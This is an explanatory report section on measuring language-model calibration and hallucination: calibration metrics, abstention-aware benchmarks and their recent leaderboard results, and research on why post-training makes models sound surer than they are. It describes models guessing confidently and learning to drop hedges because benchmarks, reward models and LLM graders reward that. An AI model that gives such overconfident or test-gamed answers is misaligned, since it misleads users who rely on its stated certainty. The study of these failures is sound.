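| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 points |

### Calibration error

A reliability diagram is a graph of this table, with stated confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident at every level. Points above the diagonal would mean it hedged too much.

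Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If group b has n_b of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the example, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so a model that hedges too much could also have an ECE of 0.11. The diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or hedges too much.

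A low calibration error doesn't by itself show that a model hedges well. Suppose another model also gets 68 out of 100 answers right, but says "I'm 68% sure" after every one. All its answers fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is a perfect 0. But users can't tell which answers to distrust, as with the model in the first section that always said "60% sure". The overconfident model is more helpful, because its 95% answers are right more often than its 55% ones.

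### Brier score and discrimination

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, c, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = Σ (c − y)²/N

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the sum, while a wrong answer at 55% adds about 0.30. The score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a speaker gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. For this reason, some developers also use the Brier score as a training reward.

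The overconfident model has a Brier score of about 0.21, and the model that always says 68% has one of about 0.22. The scores are so close because two effects nearly cancel. For answers grouped by their exact stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration penalty + A(1 − A) − credit for separating answers

A is the overall accuracy, so A(1 − A) is 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.218, for both models. The calibration penalty is the weighted average of the squared gaps, which is 0.014 for the overconfident model. The credit is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's accuracy and 68%, which is 0.021. The model that always says 68% has a penalty and a credit of 0. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a lower Brier score doesn't by itself show that calibration has improved.

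AUROC, the measure of discrimination from earlier sections, looks only at the ranking. Pair each of the 68 right answers with each of the 32 wrong ones, which makes 2,176 pairs. In the overconfident model's results, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,124 pairs, and the two tie in 688. Counting each tie as half gives:

AUROC = (1,124 + 344)/2,176 ≈ 0.67

For the model that always gives 68% confidence, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random confidence. Unlike ECE, AUROC doesn't measure whether the percentages match accuracy. If we divided all the overconfident model's percentages by ten, its confidence would be 9.5% for answers that are right 85% of the time, but its AUROC would still be 0.67.

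This kind of overconfidence is the easier fault to fix. If the same pattern holds on new questions, a developer can replace "95%" with "85%", "75%" with "60%" and "55%" with "50%". That brings the ECE to about 0 and the Brier score to 0.197. Relabelling can't help the model that always says 68%, because it gives every answer the same label.

### Risk and coverage

A developer who plans to withhold doubtful answers needs to know how many answers will remain and how many of those will be wrong. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

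coverage = (right + wrong)/all questions

risk = wrong/(right + wrong)

A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the developer lowers the confidence required. For the overconfident model, it passes through three points:

| Answers shown | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% only | 40% | 15% |
| 75% and above | 80% | 27.5% |
| All | 100% | 32% |

Because the model always reports 68% confidence, a developer who filters its answers by confidence can only show all of them or none. Showing a random selection would leave the error rate at about 32%, whatever share of the answers was shown.

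The curve depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer relies on the percentages as stated. To measure this, Terven and colleagues score each system at a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and declining earns nothing, which is the confidence target scheme on a different scale. At a threshold of 70%, the overconfident model answers everything it labels 75% or 95%, getting 58 right and 22 wrong, and earns 0.3 × 58 − 0.7 × 22 = 2 points over the 100 questions. If it had answered only the 95% group, it would have earned 6. It lost two thirds of the available points through overconfidence, because it should have withheld the answers it labelled 75%, which were right only 60% of the time.

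Terven and colleagues used these measures to compare two ways of filtering answers from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. For the first, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability using 500 trivia questions. For the second, they used a trained copy of the model as a separate checker. On new trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the checker raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the checker still beat the simpler filter but scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

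### Ways a test can mislead

Confidence usually takes many values, so researchers sort it into ranges called bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. Wang and Zhang used ten bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 99% confidence and gets 90 right, then gives 100 answers at 91% and gets them all right. In a bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap between them is zero. Two narrower bins that separated these groups would each show a gap of 9 percentage points. Ten equal-width bins work poorly for many language models because most of their stated percentages can fall in the top bin, as they did in the earlier tests of small Qwen models. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this problem, unless the model keeps repeating the same percentage.

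Narrow bins need more data, because ECE counts chance deviations as error. A perfectly calibrated model whose answers are spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.045 by chance with 500 answers, and about 0.014 with 5,000. Wang and Zhang used 500 questions from each question set, so a calibration error of a few hundredths in their results is hard to tell from zero. The Brier score needs no bins and doesn't have this upward bias, though it still varies from sample to sample.

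In the 100-answer example, the strength of the evidence differs a lot between groups. If each answer had a true 55% chance of being right, 11 out of 20 would be right on average, so getting 10 is not meaningful evidence of overconfidence. With a true 95% chance, 34 or fewer out of 40 would be right only about 1% of the time, so the overconfidence in that group is probably real. To measure this kind of uncertainty, Terven and colleagues resampled their questions and training runs 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between methods each time.

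Calibration scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. A model that always says it is 95% confident has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 on a test where it gets 94% right, and 0.45 on one where it gets half right. The Brier score also depends on difficulty. A model that always states its average accuracy scores 0.25 if that accuracy is 50% and 0.09 if it is 90%, so a Brier score of 0.09 may mean only that the questions were easy. Researchers should compare models on the same questions and also report the score each model would get by stating the same confidence every time.

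Tests that are hard by design can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If the test's makers remove 800 of the questions it got right because they were too easy, 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones remain. The model now looks 40 points overconfident, though neither its answers nor its confidence changed. Choosing which questions to remove based on a range of models' answers weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it, since models get many of the same questions right.

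Graders can also misjudge hedged answers. A program that looks for exact matches will accept "1912" but reject "probably 1912". It will also reject a correct name that is missing from its list of accepted answers. If a model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, but the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in 20, the measured accuracy is about 90% and the model appears overconfident by about 5 points. Language models are more flexible graders, but they need a rule for borderline cases. "It was 1912 or possibly 1913" could count as a right answer, a partly right one or two claims. If the instructions allow only "correct" and "incorrect", the grader has to give even "I don't know" one of those labels. A safer method is to remove the hedges first, have the grader check the bare claim, and score the hedges separately. People should then check a sample of the grades,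 including plenty of hedged answers.

The last mistake is to measure confidence only on the questions a model chose to answer. If the overconfident model withheld every answer below 95% confidence, its Brier score on the remaining 40 would improve from 0.21 to 0.14, even though the model itself hadn't changed. Its AUROC would drop from 0.67 to 0.5, because every remaining answer has the same confidence. Terven and colleagues avoid this by calculating both measures on the same full set of proposed answers for every method, before filtering any out. A developer can do the same by asking the model for a best guess and a confidence on every question, including those it would normally decline.

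### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Most public leaderboards don't publish reliability diagrams, but several count wrong answers separately from abstentions. This is a cruder test but much easier to run on many models. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, was an early example. It sorted answers to short factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and OpenAI suggested subtracting a penalty for each incorrect answer.

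Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, developed that suggestion into a larger test. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. Models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A second model then grades each reply. For a question whose answer is 24.8, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. The main measures are:

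net score = 100 × (right − wrong)/all questions

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The benchmark subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark launched in November 2025.

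The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, so it doesn't measure how likely a given answer is to be wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, Haiku got about 16 right and 22 wrong, and GPT-5 got about 39 right and 49 wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, more than half of each model's answers were wrong, though Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers.

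A model can raise its hallucination rate by learning something. If it has 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, its rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 22/31, or 71%. This affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In this example, the extra right answer would lower the model's overall score very slightly.

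The benchmark's main limitation is that it doesn't account for hedging. The grader uses "not attempted" only when a reply contains no answer, so an incorrect reply such as "I think it's 28.0, but I'm not sure" should count as wrong, the same as a flat "28.0". The test therefore measures whether a model declines to answer at the right times, but not how it words the answers it gives. Some of the hallucinations on the leaderboard may be careful guesses, though the instruction to answer only when confident discourages guessing.

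Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closer to measuring calibration. Its standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, so researchers can report calibration error alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt for HLE-Diamond, a revised subset of 1,000 questions, but publishes only accuracy. All ten models in the study of penalties described earlier were far too confident on the original exam.

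A model's calibration error on a hard exam can fall because it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence scores are no more informative. A model that gives 85% confidence for every answer has an error of 0.75 when it gets 10% right and 0.35 when it gets 50% right, but its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either case. Researchers could check for this by using the same scores to report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

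### Recent results

Accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience rose quickly. The best model got 39% right in November 2025. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57% in April 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% by September. Wrong answers didn't fall as steadily. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro had led on accuracy with 54% but had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its predecessor's hallucination rate by 38 points. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 55% on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

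The table converts these and other published figures into approximate counts per 100 questions. For the Claude Fable models and Claude 4.1 Opus, the number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model, original test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
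| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 58% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 88% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 23 | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 63% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had very different hallucination rates, but the answers they gave were wrong about equally often. Gemini 3 Pro answered almost every question and knew more. Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has far fewer gaps in its knowledge.

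Higher accuracy came with slightly more wrong answers in two cases. Per 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 7 more right than Claude 4.1 Opus and about 2 more wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 2 more right than Claude Fable 5 and about 2 more wrong, so its net score stayed at 43. Fable 5.1 may simply have attempted more questions. The Fable 5 figures are August results from Artificial Analysis, which ran both Fable models with a fallback to another model. The difference between them is small and may not reflect the Fable models alone.

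Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's latest models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The number of wrong answers must therefore have fallen by about half. This is good evidence that a model can learn more and guess less at the same time.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply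 that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Roughly 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with roughly 24% of Fable's.

Carbon is better for users who can't check answers, while Fable is better for those who can check them easily and want as many right answers as possible. The published figures don't show which model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, because they give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. If Fable withheld its 27 least certain answers per 100 questions, its coverage would match Carbon's. Its risk might also drop to 7%, but only if at least 17 of those 27 answers were wrong. Testing this would require a confidence score for every answer.

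A very low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score wasn't among the top three, which would mean that it got fewer than half of the questions right. On the old version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't know much specialist material, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

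Small leads in net score also mean little. With 3,000 questions, the luck of which questions are on the test gives a score like Fable's a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the two Claude models could easily change. Strengths vary by subject too. When Jackson and colleagues compared the six fields, three companies each had a model that came first in at least one. Memorisation of the published questions seems to be a minor problem. It would make models do better on those questions than on the private ones, but across 86 models, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions.

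### Scoring long answers

The questions in these benchmarks each have one short factual answer, while people often ask for a biography or a report. A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a serious mistake, so its score depends heavily on how the grader combines the parts. For example, GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. Its main score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion for the task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 31%. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 only about 25% of the time. Similarly, "I'm 90% sure" after a long answer is ambiguous, because being 90% sure of each claim is very different from being 90% sure that the whole answer is right.

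The right scoring rule depends on how people will use the answer. Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. That is sensible for a court filing, where one invented case can ruin the filing, but too strict for a list of things to do in Lisbon. Pass-or-fail scores also can't measure whether an answer's hedges were on its weakest claims.

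To measure that, a developer can apply the 100-answer procedure to individual claims. The steps are to split each answer into claims that someone could check separately, estimate how certain each one sounds, look up whether it is true, and calculate the usual scores. Take the short biography of a Belgian composer from the previous section, and suppose that only the date is wrong:

| Claim | Decisiveness | True? | Squared error |
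|---|---|---|---|
| He was Belgian | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| He died in 1912 | 0.90 | No | 0.81 |
| He may have taught in Ghent | 0.50 | Yes | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.35. Rewording the date so that its decisiveness falls to 0.40 improves the score to 0.14. This version of the score compares the wording with the facts, whereas faithfulness would compare it with the model's internal confidence.

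Deleting the date would improve the score further, to 0.13, even though the date may be what the reader wanted most. Adding obvious facts would also improve it. The developer therefore also needs to measure how much the answer contains, for example by listing the facts a good biography should include and calculating the share that the model got right. Reporting this share next to the Brier score shows when a model scores well only by leaving things out.

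Claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together. If a model confuses a composer with his brother, the dates, teachers and works may all be wrong. Twenty biographies with ten claims each are therefore much weaker evidence than 200 separate questions. A developer who resamples the data to estimate the margin of error should draw whole biographies rather than individual claims.

### Questions with no agreed answer

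Benchmarks usually leave out questions that don't have a single answer. Jackson and colleagues, for example, removed ambiguous questions or rewrote them, so "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. This makes grading much more reliable, but it removes the questions where the best reply is to ask for more detail or state an assumption. Testing whether a model replies this way requires ambiguous questions with a list of acceptable replies. For the original legal question, the list could include asking which country's law the user means or naming a case along with its jurisdiction, while confidently naming one case with no context would fail.

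Developers can grade a model's forecasts once the outcomes are known. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by June, the developer stores the forecast and calculates its Brier score in July. The test should include all the forecasts, since people are more likely to remember the surprising ones.

When experts disagree, one option is to compare the model's confidence with the split among them. Suppose 70 out of 100 doctors would recommend an operation. A model asked whether a randomly chosen doctor would recommend it gets the best expected Brier score by answering 70%. This score measures how well the model knows expert opinion, and the majority may still be wrong about the operation. The model should therefore word its reply as a statement about doctors, such as "most doctors would recommend the operation, but a sizeable minority wouldn't", which a grader can check against a survey.

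Without a survey, graders can use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. A rubric for a disputed treatment might require the reply to mention both main options, explain why experts disagree and avoid presenting either option as settled. Two or more specialists should write it independently, because one specialist might treat their own side of the dispute as the correct answer.

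Questions of taste, such as which of two novels is better, have no correct answer, so a grader can't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. The grader can still check whether the reply states its standard for judging and gets the facts right.

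## Why trained models sound surer than they are

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know". ChatGPT's answer included only an empty hedge that the meaning could vary "depending on context".

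Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict text. Post-training then uses example conversations, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers to turn it into an assistant. Pretraining explains why a model produces false statements, and post-training helps explain why the finished chatbot still presents them as fact.

### Pretraining and facts without a pattern

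The argument about pretraining, which first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones chosen at random. The model counts a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model makes errors in its writing at least about twice as often as on this test:

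writing error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − T/F − δ

T is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the kind of text it learned to imitate.

Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training text. It has no information about the date, so it assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so on the test the model counts every date as false, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the test error rate is 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

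The model's probability of 1/365 for each date in this example is reasonable. The problem arises when the program picks one date and writes "Her birthday is 7 March", which sounds as certain as a statement of a well-known fact.

Models rarely make such errors in spelling, which follows patterns they can learn, or on country capitals, which appear often in the training text. Birthdays have no pattern, so errors depend on how many people are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people missing from that text, so a base model should get at least 20% of those further questions wrong. The facts that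 appear once indicate how many others are missing, and the model may still get those facts right.

The 20% figure is exact only for unlimited data. For N training examples, the full formula also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, a small term for the number of possible dates, and δ. If δ is zero, the minimum error rate it guarantees is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model could have an error rate as low as about 20%, so the bound can't be raised much.

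The proof assumes that everything in the training text is true, that questions come from the same source as the text, and that each fact has only one possible wording. Real training breaks all three assumptions, but in ways that should lead to more errors, so the conclusion isn't weakened much. The assumption that δ is small matters far more, and pretraining tends to make it true. If a model wrote statements above the cut-off too often, lowering their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes those probabilities down.

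Post-training has other goals, so δ need not stay small. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors at all. It gives that phrase a probability of 1, so if the training text never uses it, δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program that answers from a calculator and a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound explains why base models make things up, but it doesn't show that a chatbot must answer when unsure.

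Adding "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the proof also covers text that contains them. If 30% of the questions about obscure people in the training text received that reply, a base model would learn to give it about 30% of the time and to give a date the rest of the time.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but many tests that developers use to compare models give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than declining. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply with some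 invented facts.

A few tests that penalise made-up answers can't outweigh all the others, because declining to answer lowers a model's score on almost all of them. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with chatbots that start too many replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to correct that habit, since dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

In an experiment added to the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then added a check in which each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This table shows the results per 100 questions. The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus a score that deducts one point per mistake.

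| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the mistakes in three of the models and one third of Claude's. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

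Kalai and colleagues also told the models how the test would score them. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. This supports the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that models don't decline often enough when mistakes are heavily penalized.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour the less careful version of a model, but it doesn't show that these scores made the models overconfident. The scores can only have that effect if developers choose or train models to do well on such tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how scoring can directly shape behaviour through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. One popular method, GRPO,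 takes several attempts at the same question and compares each one's reward with the average.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard maths problem. It gets one right, which earns 1. It gets six wrong and answers "I don't know" once, and these seven attempts each earn 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the right attempt is 0.875 above average and the other seven are 0.125 below. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong answer. If all eight attempts earn 0, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the problem and never learns to decline, even on problems it always gets wrong.

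*The Missing "I Don't Know"* uses this to explain Yin's finding that, after training on school maths problems, models hallucinated when using software tools. The explanation is plausible, but it would be much stronger with a comparison between two copies of a model, only one of which was rewarded for declining to answer.

### Objections to the incentive argument

The most sweeping objection is that better scoring can't help because models can't tell when to decline. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model cannot detect when its text lacks a basis in fact. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model produces when the context resembles those where it appeared in training.

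The first part of the objection is too strong. Sampling, probes and adjusted token probabilities all separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models decline more often when they are less confident. The objection does apply to errors a model repeats every time, which leave much weaker signals, so better scoring would probably reduce guesses about obscure birthdays more than confident mistakes about the capital of Tanzania. The second part may be true, but it does little to weaken the case for better scoring, because a learned habit of declining is useful if it occurs mostly on questions the model would get wrong.

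Kalai and colleagues also dispute the objection that search and larger models will make the problem disappear. They reply that search sometimes fails to find an answer, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess. Some answers are also unavailable, such as the birthday of a person who has never published it.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for mistakes, but they acknowledge that this may not carry over to ordinary conversation. People rarely state a penalty there, so a model could learn to keep guessing unless its instructions mention one.

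The argument is also limited to whether a model answers, and doesn't cover how it words the answer. Where graders ignore hedges, right-or-wrong scoring can explain why models guess, but not why they don't add "probably" to their guesses.

### Human preferences

Trained models may sound surer than they are partly because of the people who rate their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two replies and choose the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If annotators even slightly dislike hedges, the chatbot can learn to avoid them.

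Zhou and colleagues looked for this bias at each step, using models from 2023 and earlier. They first compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF. The base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, as did a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on example replies. The versions trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

One study tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 wordings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges averaged −1.86. A chatbot trained to score well on this reward model would learn to state answers plainly. Most chatbots in the study did so, and only 5% of their answers to ordinary prompts contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty.

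Zhou and colleagues looked at four of the datasets behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the losing texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So annotators preferred plain statements, which readers still take as confident, to both hedged and emphatic ones.

These differences are small, and they don't prove that annotators objected to the hedges themselves. People often hedge when they know less, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The reward model's scores are better evidence because the questions stayed the same while the wording changed, but they come from a single reward model.

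A small bias can still have a large effect, because training exaggerates it. Suppose annotators choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would score the plain version higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers usually limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point, with a setting called β. In the usual form of RLHF, the best possible chatbot multiplies its original odds of choosing the plain version by:

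e^(reward difference/β)

With β at 0.1, this is e², or about 7.4. A model that hedged half of these answers before training would hedge only about 12% of them afterward. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and the reward depends on many other things, but an annotator bias that is hard to see in the data could remove most of a chatbot's hedges.

### Calibration before and after post-training

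Post-training can change a model's probabilities as well as its words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's probabilities for options A to D with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but it became noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

Rewards for right answers could produce this effect even without human annotators. Suppose a model assigns 60% to option A and 40% to option B, and these probabilities are accurate. If it chooses between them in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If it always chooses A, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the evidence for A is no stronger than before. The OpenAI charts don't show whether this or the human ratings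 changed GPT-4 more.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to current models, since GPT-4, Llama 2 and GPT-3 are all several generations old. *I-CALM* (2026) cites two earlier works for the claim that RLHF can amplify overconfident language, but doesn't retest it. There is good evidence that overconfidence itself has persisted. Most of the wrong answers in the 2026 tests by Sadi and colleagues had no hedge, and the four models in the *Nature* experiment were reasoning models from 2025. But neither study shows whether annotators caused the overconfidence. Companies now also ask models, in published rules, to express uncertainty, and training on those rules may offset some of the bias. Comparing the base and finished versions of a recent model, as Zhou and colleagues did, would provide much better evidence.

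### Language models as graders

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade answers, both in benchmarks and in training. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether these graders treat hedged answers fairly. The researchers had GPT-4o add hedges or expressions of certainty to 2,000 answers to factual questions, half written by GPT-4 and half by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, without changing the facts. Each grader received a reference answer and only had to decide whether the reply was correct.

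This table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each grader accepted. An ideal grader would accept every right answer and no wrong ones, whatever the wording.

| Grader | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 77% | 15% | 10% |
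| GPT-4-turbo | 87% | 89% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% | 18% | 11% |

Four of the five graders were stricter with hedged answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, was slightly more lenient with them. The effects were generally smaller for Bing's answers.

If a developer used GPT-4o's verdicts as a training reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about 0.55 points if stated plainly and 0.43 if hedged. The plain version would earn more at any level of confidence, so the model would learn never to hedge, even when it is unsure. With GPT-4-turbo as the grader, the hedged version would always earn slightly more, so the model would learn to hedge everything.

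Hedges also affected comparisons between models. Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's replies over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time when neither had added hedges. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's replies cut this to 22.8%. A more honest model could therefore rank below a weaker one on a leaderboard that uses such a grader.

Some of the strictness may be reasonable. One of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could take as a refusal even though an answer follows. A short "probably" might lose far fewer points. All the graders date from 2024 or earlier. Newer graders are not necessarily fairer, since GPT-4o did worse here than the older GPT-4-turbo. Developers can check their own graders by having them grade the same answers with and without hedges.

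People did much better on the same task. Nine annotators graded 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version, and were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Their task differed from the one in which Zhou and colleagues found a bias, which may explain the apparent contradiction. People who have a reference answer can ignore the hedge because they only need to compare facts, while people choosing the better of two replies may treat a hedge as a sign of lower quality.

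### Signals inside the model

If training teaches models to answer when they should decline, some trace of that conflict might show in their internal signals. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in ten chatbot models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They mixed answerable questions with three unanswerable kinds: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing.

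Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared its scores for possible first words. They calculated a margin by taking the highest score for any word that could start an answer and subtracting the highest score for any word that could start a reply such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In one example, the smallest Qwen model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, which makes the leading answer word about 26 times as likely as the leading word for declining. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or decline 97.6% of the time.

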